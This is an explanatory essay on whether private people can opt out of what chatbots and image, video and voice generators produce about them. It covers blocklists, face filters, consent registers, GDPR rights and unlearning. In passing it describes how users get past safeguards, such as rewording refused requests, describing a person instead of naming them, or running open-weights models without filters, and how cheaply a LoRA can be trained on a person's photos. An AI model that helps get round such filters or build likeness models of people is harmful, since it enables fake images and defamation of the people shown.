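# Can a Private Person Opt Out of What Generative Models Produce About Them?

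## How a model comes to depict a private person

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. The best known is probably OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT; Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Developers train these programs on enormous amounts of material from the web, and users can add their own, so the output can concern almost anybody, including people who have never used such a program. It may be a false statement, a picture of something that never happened or a recording of words nobody spoke. How a person could opt out depends on how they came to appear in the output.

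### Weights, and who holds them

A generative model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determines its output for a given request. Training sets those numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Its early answers are close to random. Training then adjusts the weights slightly, again and again over millions of sentences, until the model favours likely words. Several endings are usually plausible, and the program picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Many, including Stable Diffusion, practise removing noise that has been added to pictures until they can turn pure noise into a picture that fits a caption.

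A language model spreads what it learned across its weights, which contain no list of people and no links back to sources. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts this with a search engine, whose operator can drop an entry from its index of documents. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data. That may be true of the files, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages containing personal information and Stable Diffusion to produce near-duplicates of training pictures.

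With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on the company's machines. Users reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the company can refuse any request. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weights models and run them on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that the developer's filters then often do little, because the user can run the model without them.

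Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. A user who wants better pictures of livestock, for instance, might fine-tune on photographs of cows. An add-on model, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), serves the same purpose while training far fewer numbers. The original weights stay frozen, and training produces two thin tables of numbers for each layer it covers. Multiplied together, they give a correction the same size as the layer. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million numbers, but a rank-16 correction needs only two tables of 1,000 by 16, or 32,000 numbers in all. People can share the resulting small file and use it with the original model.

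### A nurse and three cases

A private person is someone with no public role. Models have learned little or nothing about them, and filters are not set up to recognise them. An example is a hypothetical nurse with a common name who works at a regional hospital. A few dozen photos of her are public, on the hospital's staff page, a running club's site and her friends' accounts.

In case A, a landlord types her name and town into a chatbot and asks who she is. The answer includes a conviction for stealing medicines from a ward, but she has no criminal record.

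In case B, a colleague copies her staff photo, uploads it to a hosted image editor and asks for the same picture without the uniform. The result spreads through the hospital's group chats.

In case C, a stranger collects all her public photos and uses them at home to train an add-on model for an open-weights image generator. The stranger can then make as many pictures of her as they like, in any setting.

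### Four routes into an output

The nurse can appear in an output in four ways: the model learned about her from its training data, the model invented something about her, a web search fetched a page about her, or the user supplied her photo, voice or details.

Private people are in the training data. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its curators had run a tool to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They also estimate that at least 136,000 images in the collection show somebody's résumé. The nurse's photos could easily be in a set like this.

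That alone does not let a model draw her. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of training images at which imitation begins. Training model after model on more and more pictures of one person would have cost millions of dollars. Instead, they counted how often various celebrities and politicians appeared in the training images of three versions of Stable Diffusion, generated pictures of each, and looked for the count at which the likeness jumped. They did the same for art styles. The thresholds fell between 200 and 600 images. The method assumes that every image teaches the model equally, and the models date from 2022, so the figures are a rough guide at best for current generators. Still, a few dozen photos fall well short, and many of the nurse's would have no name in the caption for a model to connect with her face.

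Text models show a similar but less clear pattern. Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people and found that larger models memorised more, as did models asked about people with a larger web presence. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) compared famous people with ordinary ones. For 100 famous people, the larger models gave dates of birth with a precision above 90 percent. In the same study, 303 residents of EU countries entered their own names into a tool that queried OpenAI's GPT-4o about traits they chose. Participants judged 45 percent of its top guesses correct. It got gender right 94 percent of the time and eye colour nearly three times in four, but date of birth less than 5 percent of the time, and occupation for 2 people out of 30.

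The evidence leans towards GPT-4o having inferred these details from people's names rather than having stored facts about them. Accuracy was 50 percent among participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background and 28 percent among those who thought it did not. Accuracy was similar for rare names (46 percent) and common ones (50 percent), although a rare name should help if the model had stored facts about its bearer. The tool also gave GPT-4o the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with random pairs of letters, which makes a lucky hit easier. Staufer and Morehouse are less sure, because GPT-4o also did fairly well on minority traits such as blue eyes, which guessing the most common answer would not explain. They cannot rule out, though, that it read too much into cues in the name. Either way, the occupation figure suggests that a chatbot without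 web access could probably not identify the nurse's occupation.

What fills the gap is often invention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked one leading open model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts brought three different wrong dates. Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can serve as such a sorter, if one counts as true whatever it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

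error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of false statements among those the model generates, |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements it could make, and δ measures how badly its probabilities match the training data. For birthdays the last two terms are small: each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and training tends to keep δ low. The sorting error is large, because nothing about a name predicts a birthday. One consequence is that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong when its initial training ends.

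A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know", and developers later train models to do so. But most tests used to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise equal one that admits ignorance. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely models are to make things up about it. Those studies mostly concern concepts, not private people, but the same is probably true of the nurse.

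Case A resembles the real case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, he has no public profile and calls himself a "regular person". *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the data-protection organisation noyb, reports that ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. All of that was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, it is unclear how ChatGPT got the true details. A single answer can evidently combine routes, and the person it describes may be unable to tell which route produced which sentence.

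A chatbot with web search fetches pages and writes its answer from them, so it can depict a person even if its weights hold nothing about them. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risk when language models collect someone's public traces. For the nurse, these would include the staff page, the race results and perhaps an old forum post, along with pages about other women with her name. Search can also help the person depicted. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to look people up online, although the false story may remain in the model.

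In the last route, the user supplies the material about the person. The image editor in case B needs no earlier trace of the nurse, since the colleague's upload contains her face and the weights contribute only what bodies and clothes generally look like. Voice-cloning software works the same way with a recording, and a chatbot will turn a pasted rumour into a news story on request. In case C, the stranger supplies the photos as training examples, so her face ends up in a set of weights on the stranger's own disk. Hawkins and colleagues found that makers of such add-ons often report using as few as 20 images, and that online tutorials estimate about 15 minutes of work on a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of video memory. A few dozen photos, far too few for Stable Diffusion to learn a face from during its general training, are therefore plenty for somebody who trains on them deliberately.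 Hawkins and colleagues' data ended in December 2024, but the targets already included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96 percent of the roughly 2,000 add-ons and other altered models they checked by hand depicted women.

A remedy for one route usually does nothing about the others. If every developer deleted everything about the nurse from its training data, the chatbot in case A could still invent a conviction, perhaps more readily than before, and the colleague and the stranger would not notice any change.

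### What a real opt-out would have to do

Four tests separate an opt-out that would help the nurse from one that helps only on paper.

1. It is open to someone the system has never heard of. A company can list politicians and film stars in advance, but nobody will think to list her.
2. It acts before the output exists. A landlord who has read about the stolen medicines will not forget it because the chatbot later stops repeating it, and a procedure like the one in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, which asks for links to chats containing the details, can start only after the fact.
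3. It covers more than one company. Otherwise she has to find every service and ask each in turn. Hong and colleagues mention a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, another large image collection, and asked for their removal; one of its makers answered that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.
4. It holds against a determined user. The colleague can reword a refused request or try another editor. The stranger, working at home, never has to ask a company for anything.

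People have proposed four broad approaches. A hosted service can refuse to produce her name or to alter photos of real people. A developer can attempt unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned about her. Platforms can take down published copies, however they were produced, and taking down a web page also keeps later searches from finding it. Lawmakers can ban certain tools, such as apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The table shows only where each approach acts, not whether it works.

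| Approach | Learned from training data | Invented by the model | Retrieved by web search | Supplied by the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking (hosted services only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlearning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takedown | After publication | After publication | At the source page, and after publication | After publication |
| Bans on tools | No | No | No | Yes |

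## The view that the service should block the person

The case for blocking starts with the fact that every request to a hosted service, and every answer, passes through one company's computers. The company can check what users type, the photos they upload, the pages the chatbot fetches, and the finished text or picture before anyone receives it. A block on the nurse's name would keep the landlord from seeing the invented conviction, whether the model made it up or found it on a web page.

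A block is also quick. Retraining a large model takes months, and nobody would do it for one nurse. Adding her name to a list takes minutes, and the block can reach every user within hours. If the company blocks the wrong person, it can reverse the change just as fast. A block that works also leaves no copies to remove, because the landlord has no answer to screenshot and the colleague has no picture to forward.

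Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, which draws on a report in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, describes a case from autumn 2026 that fits this argument. Between August and October, a 39-year-old engineer called Fernando received at least eight calls and messages from strangers who wanted a pharmacy refund, a used bicycle or a delivery of mangoes. Most of those whose source he could trace had got his private number from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and one had got it from ChatGPT. A Google search for the number found nothing, so there was no obvious web page to take down. Nobody knows why unrelated questions kept producing the same number. One researcher suspects an old business listing in the training data, and another thinks the models may favour certain sequences when they make up a number. A block works either way, because Google would only have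 to stop Gemini from writing that number. Fernando would have to ask OpenAI separately. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gave out my address and phone number* (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who also began getting customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

### Asking to be blocked

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure. Anyone can use it, with or without a ChatGPT account, and a legal representative can apply on someone's behalf. OpenAI presents it as a way to exercise rights under privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Applicants fill in a web form listing the details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, with links to the chats. They must also explain precisely why the details are inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, and prove their identity, for instance with a passport.

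Two of these demands would give the nurse trouble. First, she needs evidence of the chat, which belongs to the landlord. She could ask him for a link or put the same question to ChatGPT herself, though it may not mention the conviction again. Second, she has to show that the conviction never happened. OpenAI judges accuracy on the evidence in the request and states that it cannot investigate disputed facts. If her country issues certificates of a clean criminal record, she could send one, which would probably be enough.

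The company then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether she has a public or professional role, whether the information is accurate, current or especially sensitive, whether it comes from an official source, and how it harms her. Details about children get more protection. OpenAI considers criminal allegations separately, looking at the outcome of any proceedings and how much time has passed. No single factor is decisive, but a strong one can outweigh several others.

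Most of this favours the nurse, who is a private individual facing a false and damaging claim. But OpenAI gives weight to information that helps people assess professional services, which could count against her because a real conviction for stealing from a ward would bear directly on a nurse's work. An appeal to privacy alone might therefore not be enough, and her request depends on proving the claim false.

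If her request succeeds, OpenAI promises only that the information will stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. It does not explain how it will do this or set a deadline. Search engines and other websites are unaffected. If OpenAI refuses, she can complain to her data-protection authority.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, certain privacy laws let people object to the use of their data or ask for inaccurate details in Gemini's answers to be corrected. They can apply through Google's Help Center or choose "Report legal issue" in the menu below an answer. A correction would let Gemini go on answering questions about the nurse without the conviction, which is technically harder than leaving her out. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, asks for a name, an email address and as much detail as possible about the response, such as any web addresses it referred to, the prompt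 or a screenshot like the landlord's. Anthropic adds that it has a limited ability to find one person's information in its training data because it does not link that data to individuals, so a complaint about a specific answer gives it more information to use.

Microsoft offers less for its chatbot, Copilot. Users can flag a response or send feedback, but Microsoft's Copilot privacy FAQ names no form for having a person removed from answers. Microsoft's *Privacy support and requests* includes a general route for people without a Microsoft account. The company's most specific form, *Request to Block Bing Search Results In Europe*, concerns its search engine. European residents can use it to ask Bing to leave out particular web pages when someone searches for their name. They must list every address and every version of the name, since Bing treats a name with an accent as different from the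 same name without it. They must also say whether they hold a position of leadership, trust or safety, such as teacher, police officer or doctor, so the nurse would presumably have to answer yes. The form has no place for an invented conviction, because it has no web address. Microsoft also says in *How to report a concern or contact Bing* that it removes search results only in a narrow set of circumstances.

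Accounts of Meta's form conflict. *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, Saltman's post on the blog of a company that sells software for deleting old posts, describes a single box to tick, for people concerned about their details appearing in a response from one of Meta's models. Saltman quotes Meta as saying that it does not let people correct or delete information about them that it obtained from third parties. AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists three options, including correction and deletion. Meta may have changed the form between the two accounts, or may show different versions in different places. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) confirms that people without a Meta account can also object, but must give more detail and supporting documents. Meta weighs the applicant's reasonable expectations against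 the benefits and risks to itself and others. If it accepts an objection, it stops using the data for the purpose in question. People who also want the data erased must ask for that in the form's free-text field, which is easy to miss.

All five companies give a private person some way to complain, and none requires the person to be famous. Anthropic's process, like OpenAI's, starts with an answer the model has already given.

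### How a blocklist works

Companies rarely publish the details of their filters. The simplest kind is an output blocklist, a list of names or other strings that the service refuses to produce. Suppose the nurse is called Anna Larsen and a chatbot company has agreed to block her name.

1. An employee adds "Anna Larsen" to the list, along with likely variants such as "Larsen, Anna".
2. When a user sends a message, the software converts it to a standard form, for example lower case without accents or extra spaces, and searches it for every entry. If it finds one, the service can refuse at once, without running the model.
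3. Otherwise the model begins its answer. It generates text in pieces that are often shorter than a word, and most services display them as they arrive. "Larsen" might come as "Lar" and then "sen", so the software holds back the most recent pieces until it is certain that they do not belong to a listed name.
4. If a listed name appears, the software cuts the answer off and shows an error message, or discards the text and has the model start again.

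A service can run the check on the prompt, the output or both. Checking the prompt is enough in case A, where the landlord types the nurse's name, but not when a user asks which nurses at the hospital have criminal records. Checking the output would catch that answer, but the sentence about the theft may already be on the screen when the name appears. The service can avoid this by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, though the user then has to wait.

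Running both checks takes very little computation. A standard method, the Aho–Corasick algorithm of 1975, finds every listed string in one pass through the text, and the time it needs hardly depends on the length of the list. According to The Decoder, OpenAI nevertheless answered an earlier complaint about false personal data by arguing that blocking requests that include a name was possible but too cumbersome to be a long-term solution.

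The human judgement is probably the cumbersome part. Somebody has to decide which spellings to include and what to do about all the other Anna Larsens. A plain block on the name would stop the chatbot from discussing any of them, much as ChatGPT for a time refused to write a handful of names. The company could block the name only when it appears with the hospital or the town, which would spare most namesakes, but an answer that mentions neither would get through. Fernando's phone number is much better suited to a block list, because it belongs to one person and can be written in only a few ways.

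Blocking just the false claim is harder still. A model can word "convicted of stealing medicines" in countless ways, including "lost her licence over missing morphine", so no list could cover them all. A second model could check whether each answer that mentions the nurse accuses her of a crime, but that would be slower and would also make mistakes. In the exchange that The Decoder describes, OpenAI said that it could not correct one person's data without compromising ChatGPT's ability to filter out everything about them. The realistic option at the time was for the service to say nothing about the person, which would be fine for the nurse.

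### How a likeness filter works

Pictures and videos need other checks, because a face has no spelling. A service can look for a person's likeness at several stages.

The service can start by checking the prompt against a list of names, as before. Users get around such a list by describing the person, for instance by asking for the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* instead of naming the actor, so the service needs either more entries or a model that can work out whom a user means. This stage hardly matters for the nurse, since image generators have probably never learned her face.

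The main danger to her comes from uploaded photos. A service can refuse all photos of real people, refuse only certain edits, such as removing clothes, accept photos if the user promises that the person has agreed, or compare each face with a register and refuse or allow the people on it. The first two rules work without identifying the person in the photo. Software that finds faces in pictures is old and reliable, and a service that refuses to undress anybody will also refuse to undress the nurse. This is the blocking approach's main advantage for a private person, since it protects people the company has never heard of and requires nothing of them. Refusing all photos of people also stops users from editing their own holiday pictures, while a ban on sexual edits alone barely affects ordinary users. But companies don't always enforce such a ban consistently, as tests of Grok, the chatbot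 of Elon Musk's company xAI, have shown.

Comparing a face with a register takes more machinery. A neural network, trained on many photos of many people, converts the face into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. Training adjusts the network until two photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. The usual way to compare two lists, **a** and **b**, is

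similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the lists' lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and unrelated faces score near 0. The service declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold.

If the nurse's staff photo scores 0.71 against a picture from her running club and 0.46 against one of her sister, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 gets both right. A threshold of 0.4 would also block her sister's picture, and a threshold of 0.75 would miss the running club picture. No threshold is right for every pair of photos, so the company has to choose which kind of mistake it would rather make.

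The choice gets harder as the register grows. Let *f* be the chance that two different people match by accident, and *N* the number of faces on the register. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a photo of somebody who is not on the register matches at least one face on it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million, a register of 10,000 celebrities would set off a false alarm for about 1 percent of photos of other people, and a register of a million private people would do so for 63 percent. The company can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold. Good systems can do this with clear frontal photos, but a stricter threshold also misses more real matches when the photo is blurred or taken from the side. A filter that works for a list of film stars may therefore not work for a list that anybody can join.

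The last check is on the finished picture. The software can run the same comparison on it to catch a listed face that the earlier checks missed. It can also compare the picture with the user's upload to see whether a real person's face remains after the edit, which requires no register. Video requires checks on many frames. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a system of this type, which checked prompts, several frames of each video and transcripts of the sound.

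### Sora and the opt-in rule

OpenAI's video app Sora was, for some months, the best-known attempt at a consent register. When it launched on September 30, 2025, it was supposed to block the use of a living person's face and voice until that person enrolled. Enrolled users made a reusable version of themselves, first called a cameo and later a character. They chose who could put it in a video and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video in which their character appeared, including other users' drafts, and delete or report it. Stricter settings limited big changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing scenes. Despite these controls, some people abused enrolled likenesses.

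An opt-in rule suits the nurse much better than a right to object, because it protects her even if she has never heard of Sora. In MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the national executive director of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, argued to NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. A nurse working shifts would be even less able to do so than a union with paid staff.

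The rule failed at first. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, and within weeks of the launch OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union and several talent agencies. The company tightened its filters against copying faces and voices without express consent and promised to answer complaints "expeditiously".

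The opt-in rule covered only the living. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. rewriting his "I Have a Dream" speech, and Robin Williams's daughter begged fans to stop sending her videos of her father. After King's estate complained, OpenAI agreed to take down the King videos and, as MacRumors reports, to let estates opt out by asking for a person's likeness to be kept out of cameos. It still maintained that there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures.

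These repairs mostly helped people with agents and unions, but the failure that Cranston found posed little threat to the nurse, because Sora would probably have needed a photo of her. Her protection therefore depended on the rule for uploaded photos, which OpenAI relaxed. By March 23, 2026, according to OpenAI, users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied tighter content limits to these videos than to videos of enrolled characters, and even tighter limits if the photo showed a child. It also watermarked videos that users shared.

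The change is understandable, since many people want to animate pictures of relatives, such as grandmothers, few of whom will enrol. But an attestation is only the user's word. The colleague in case B would readily tick the box, and the nurse would receive no notice, whereas an enrolled person could see every video made with their character. After the change, her protection came mostly from the limits on content and very little from the register. OpenAI shut Sora down on April 26, 2026, about a month after publishing that description, so there was little time to learn how often people lied in their attestations.

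### Enrolling a face with YouTube

Google's YouTube runs a register for likeness detection, which looks for enrolled faces in uploaded videos rather than controlling what anyone generates. It has a wider reach than a block inside a single generator because it covers videos made with any program, but it can act only once a fake exists.

The feature began in October 2025 with well-known creators, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported that YouTube opened it to a group of politicians and journalists in March 2026 but declined to say exactly who was in the group. In May YouTube announced access for all channel owners aged 18 and over, which PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* describes as a gradual rollout.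 The nurse could join if she opens a channel and lives in a country where YouTube offers the feature.

Some people will dislike the terms of enrolment. YouTube requires a government identity document and a short selfie video, and verification can take up to five days. It computes a template of the person's face from the selfie and their own videos. It searches each newly uploaded video once for that template, so it may never find fakes that were already on the site. It keeps the template, the selfie and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last signed in, but deletes them if the person leaves the scheme sooner. It promises not to train Google's generative models on this material without consent. Staff who review a removal request may see a still from the selfie, though PPC Land notes that the uploader does not learn the creator's name. TechRadar reports that creators have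 reacted badly to the demand for identity documents. Without an identity check, however, a stranger could enrol as the nurse.

Detection also has a small downside for people who have not enrolled, because the software has to scan every face in a new video, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. YouTube states that it immediately discards the data for faces that do not match and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled.

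A match only puts the video on a list for the enrolled person to review. They can archive it, make a copyright claim or ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules. YouTube may refuse, for example if it considers the video parody or satire. The list can also contain genuine footage, which the privacy rules do not cover. For voices, YouTube says on its help page only that it aims to extend detection to sound during 2026.

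### Listed voices

Companies that sell voice cloning can filter much as image services do. Software converts a recording into numbers that describe the speaker's voice and compares them with the numbers for protected people. In 2024 ElevenLabs, one of the best-known of these companies, introduced "no-go voices" to stop users from cloning the voices of election candidates, starting with those in the United States and Britain. A list of candidates would not protect the nurse.

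A live consent check would protect her better. Before making a clone, the service displays a sentence, gives the speaker a short time to read it aloud, and compares that reading with the recording the user wants to copy. The colleague might have the nurse's voicemail greeting, but it will not contain the sentence on the screen. To pass the check, the colleague would need her help or a clone of her voice from another company that did not ask for her consent.

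## The view that the person should be removed from the model

A filter leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the landlord's chatbot gives him the nurse's real street, Mill Road, as well as the invented conviction, because the model learned the street from an old forum post. Blocking her name stops the chatbot from showing him the street, but the company still has the weights that produce it. On this view, the company has only hidden her data, and a right to erasure has to apply to the weights.

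There are also practical reasons to remove the person from the model. A filter protects the nurse only where somebody runs it, and *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could easily disable the one that came with the first version of Stable Diffusion. A filter can also miss an unexpected wording, while a model that no longer holds the street cannot leak it. A blocklist also creates a new record of the people who wanted to be left alone. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) similarly distinguishes between suppressing an output and removing what lies behind it. A model that never shows the unwanted material may still encode it, in a form that an attacker could perhaps recover.

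### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

Three provisions of the GDPR matter most here. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand a correction. Article 17 lets them demand erasure on certain grounds, for instance if the organisation processed the data unlawfully, or if the person objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to keep processing the data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

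The nurse could use Article 16 of the GDPR to have the conviction corrected. Mill Road is correct, so she would need Article 17, the right to erasure, to have it removed. But these rights cover only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a set of weights never counts as personal data, she can use these rights against the chatbot's answers but not against the model.

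### Whether weights are personal data

European authorities have disagreed about this. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. In its example, a model splits the name Mia Müller into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns only how likely one piece is to follow another in a given context. In the authority's view, neither the pieces nor these relationships point to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle identification number does.

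The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it doubted that this changed the legal position. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and takes proportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, checking the results requires the training data, and getting past a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

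Under Hamburg's conclusion, the nurse still has some rights. The paper discusses a person who types their own name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information, which is nearly case A. That person can demand access, correction and, where the law provides for it, erasure, at least for the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The organisation could presumably comply by adding a block.

The weak point is the assumption that personal data comes out only under a specialist's attack. Staufer and Morehouse reliably got famous people's birth dates out of the larger models, and Gemini gave out Fernando's phone number unasked. It is hard to maintain that the weights hold nothing about well-known people, at least. Hamburg's view is closer to the truth for the nurse, but only because models have learned so little about her.

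Other German regulators were less categorical. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that in October 2024 the Baden-Württemberg authority took the view that people may be identifiable from the numbers in an AI system.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, answered the question for the whole EU in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so nobody can assume that a model trained on such data is anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

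1. that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may judge a public model differently from one that only a company's employees can use. The board also expressly includes inaccurate data that a model infers statistically. A model that gives out Mill Road in answer to an ordinary question would fail the test.

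Some models count as personal data by design. The board's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. The stranger's add-on in case C does the same with a face, so it would almost certainly count as personal data. But the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and the stranger could try to rely on that exemption until they share the files or pictures outside the household.

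The opinion does not settle the dispute between blocking and removal. The board lists output filters among the extra measures a developer can take to protect people. It also lists letting people report memorised data and the prompts that produce it, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning.

California has settled the definition by statute. A month after Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding controversial, the state's governor signed AB 1008, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act from January 2025. Under the amended act, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. This resembles the board's query test, but the rights attached to it are narrower. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person,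 and the act excludes much publicly available information, so a Californian nurse would probably have trouble using the act to remove what a developer had copied from her hospital's staff page.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian organisation noyb has twice tried to enforce accuracy against OpenAI. Its 2024 complaint concerned a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model often only guesses birth dates, in which case it has no stored date to correct, even though a birth date has one right answer that never changes and should be the easiest kind of error to fix.

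noyb filed the second complaint on March 20, 2025, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian described as a murderer in ChatGPT's output. It told the Norwegian authority that OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint to the company with a "template-answer". It argued that a general warning about inaccurate output amounts to admitting that the model cannot comply with Article 5(1)(d). It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime and to consider a fine.

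Much of the complaint is about which authority should decide it. noyb named OpenAI's American company as the respondent and described the Dublin office as a small sales operation with 22 employees on LinkedIn. It wanted to keep the case away from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which it accused of "protection by inaction". The attempt failed, and by June 30, 2025 the Irish commission was the lead authority, according to noyb's case page. The page still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

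According to a report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, noyb and Holmen remain concerned that the model may still contain the murder story, even though ChatGPT no longer repeats it. That concern may be partly misplaced. If ChatGPT made up the murders while generating its answer, the weights never contained the story, only tendencies that led the model to continue Holmen's name in that way. OpenAI would then have no stored story to erase, and fine-tuning would have to teach the model a new answer.

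### Training again without the person

The surest way to remove Mill Road from the model is to delete the forum post from the training data and retrain from scratch. Researchers define unlearning as successful if it produces a model that behaves like one retrained this way, without the data to be forgotten.

Retraining a model takes too much computing to do for each removal request. Gandikota and colleagues report that retraining Stable Diffusion on a collection without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, or more than six days on a thousand GPUs. That was for one image model from 2022, and the next request would require retraining again. A developer can collect requests and apply them all when it trains its next model, but the current one would keep giving out the person's street in the meantime.

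Retraining also works only as well as the search for the data to remove. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, the old Stable Diffusion produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the retrained version still produced 417.

A developer can plan ahead to reduce the computation needed for retraining. Under a scheme called SISA, the developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If the forum post is in part 7, the developer retrains only that model, starting from the last copy saved before the model was trained on the post. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, list the drawbacks: the developer must store many copies and run all 20 models for every answer, and each model learns from only a small share of the data.

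The same paper argues that the law does not require so much, because anonymous information is not personal data. Making her data anonymous would therefore satisfy the right to erasure, even if it still had some influence on the weights. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, however, hold that methods that only adjust a finished model fall short of the law, because they offer test results but no formal guarantee. The European board asks only for "sufficient evidence", so a developer with thorough tests might still persuade an authority.

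### Lowering the probability of a text

Most unlearning methods adjust the finished model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards. In training, the loss for a piece of text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that text. The gradient **g** describes how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that lowers it:

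θ ← θ − η**g**

For the text to be forgotten, gradient ascent reverses the sign:

θ ← θ + η**g**_F

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and assigns probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ) to "Mill Road" after "Anna Larsen lives on". At θ = 0 the probability is 50 percent. Each step of gradient ascent lowers θ by η(1 − *p*). With η = 1, the first step takes θ to −0.5 and the probability to 38 percent, and after ten steps the probability is 0.02 percent. As *p* approaches zero, 1 − *p* approaches 1, so θ continues to fall by about 1 per step for as long as the procedure runs.

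In a real model, the weights that hold information about a person also serve everything else the model can do, so trying to remove the person can ruin its other abilities. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and it writes gibberish.

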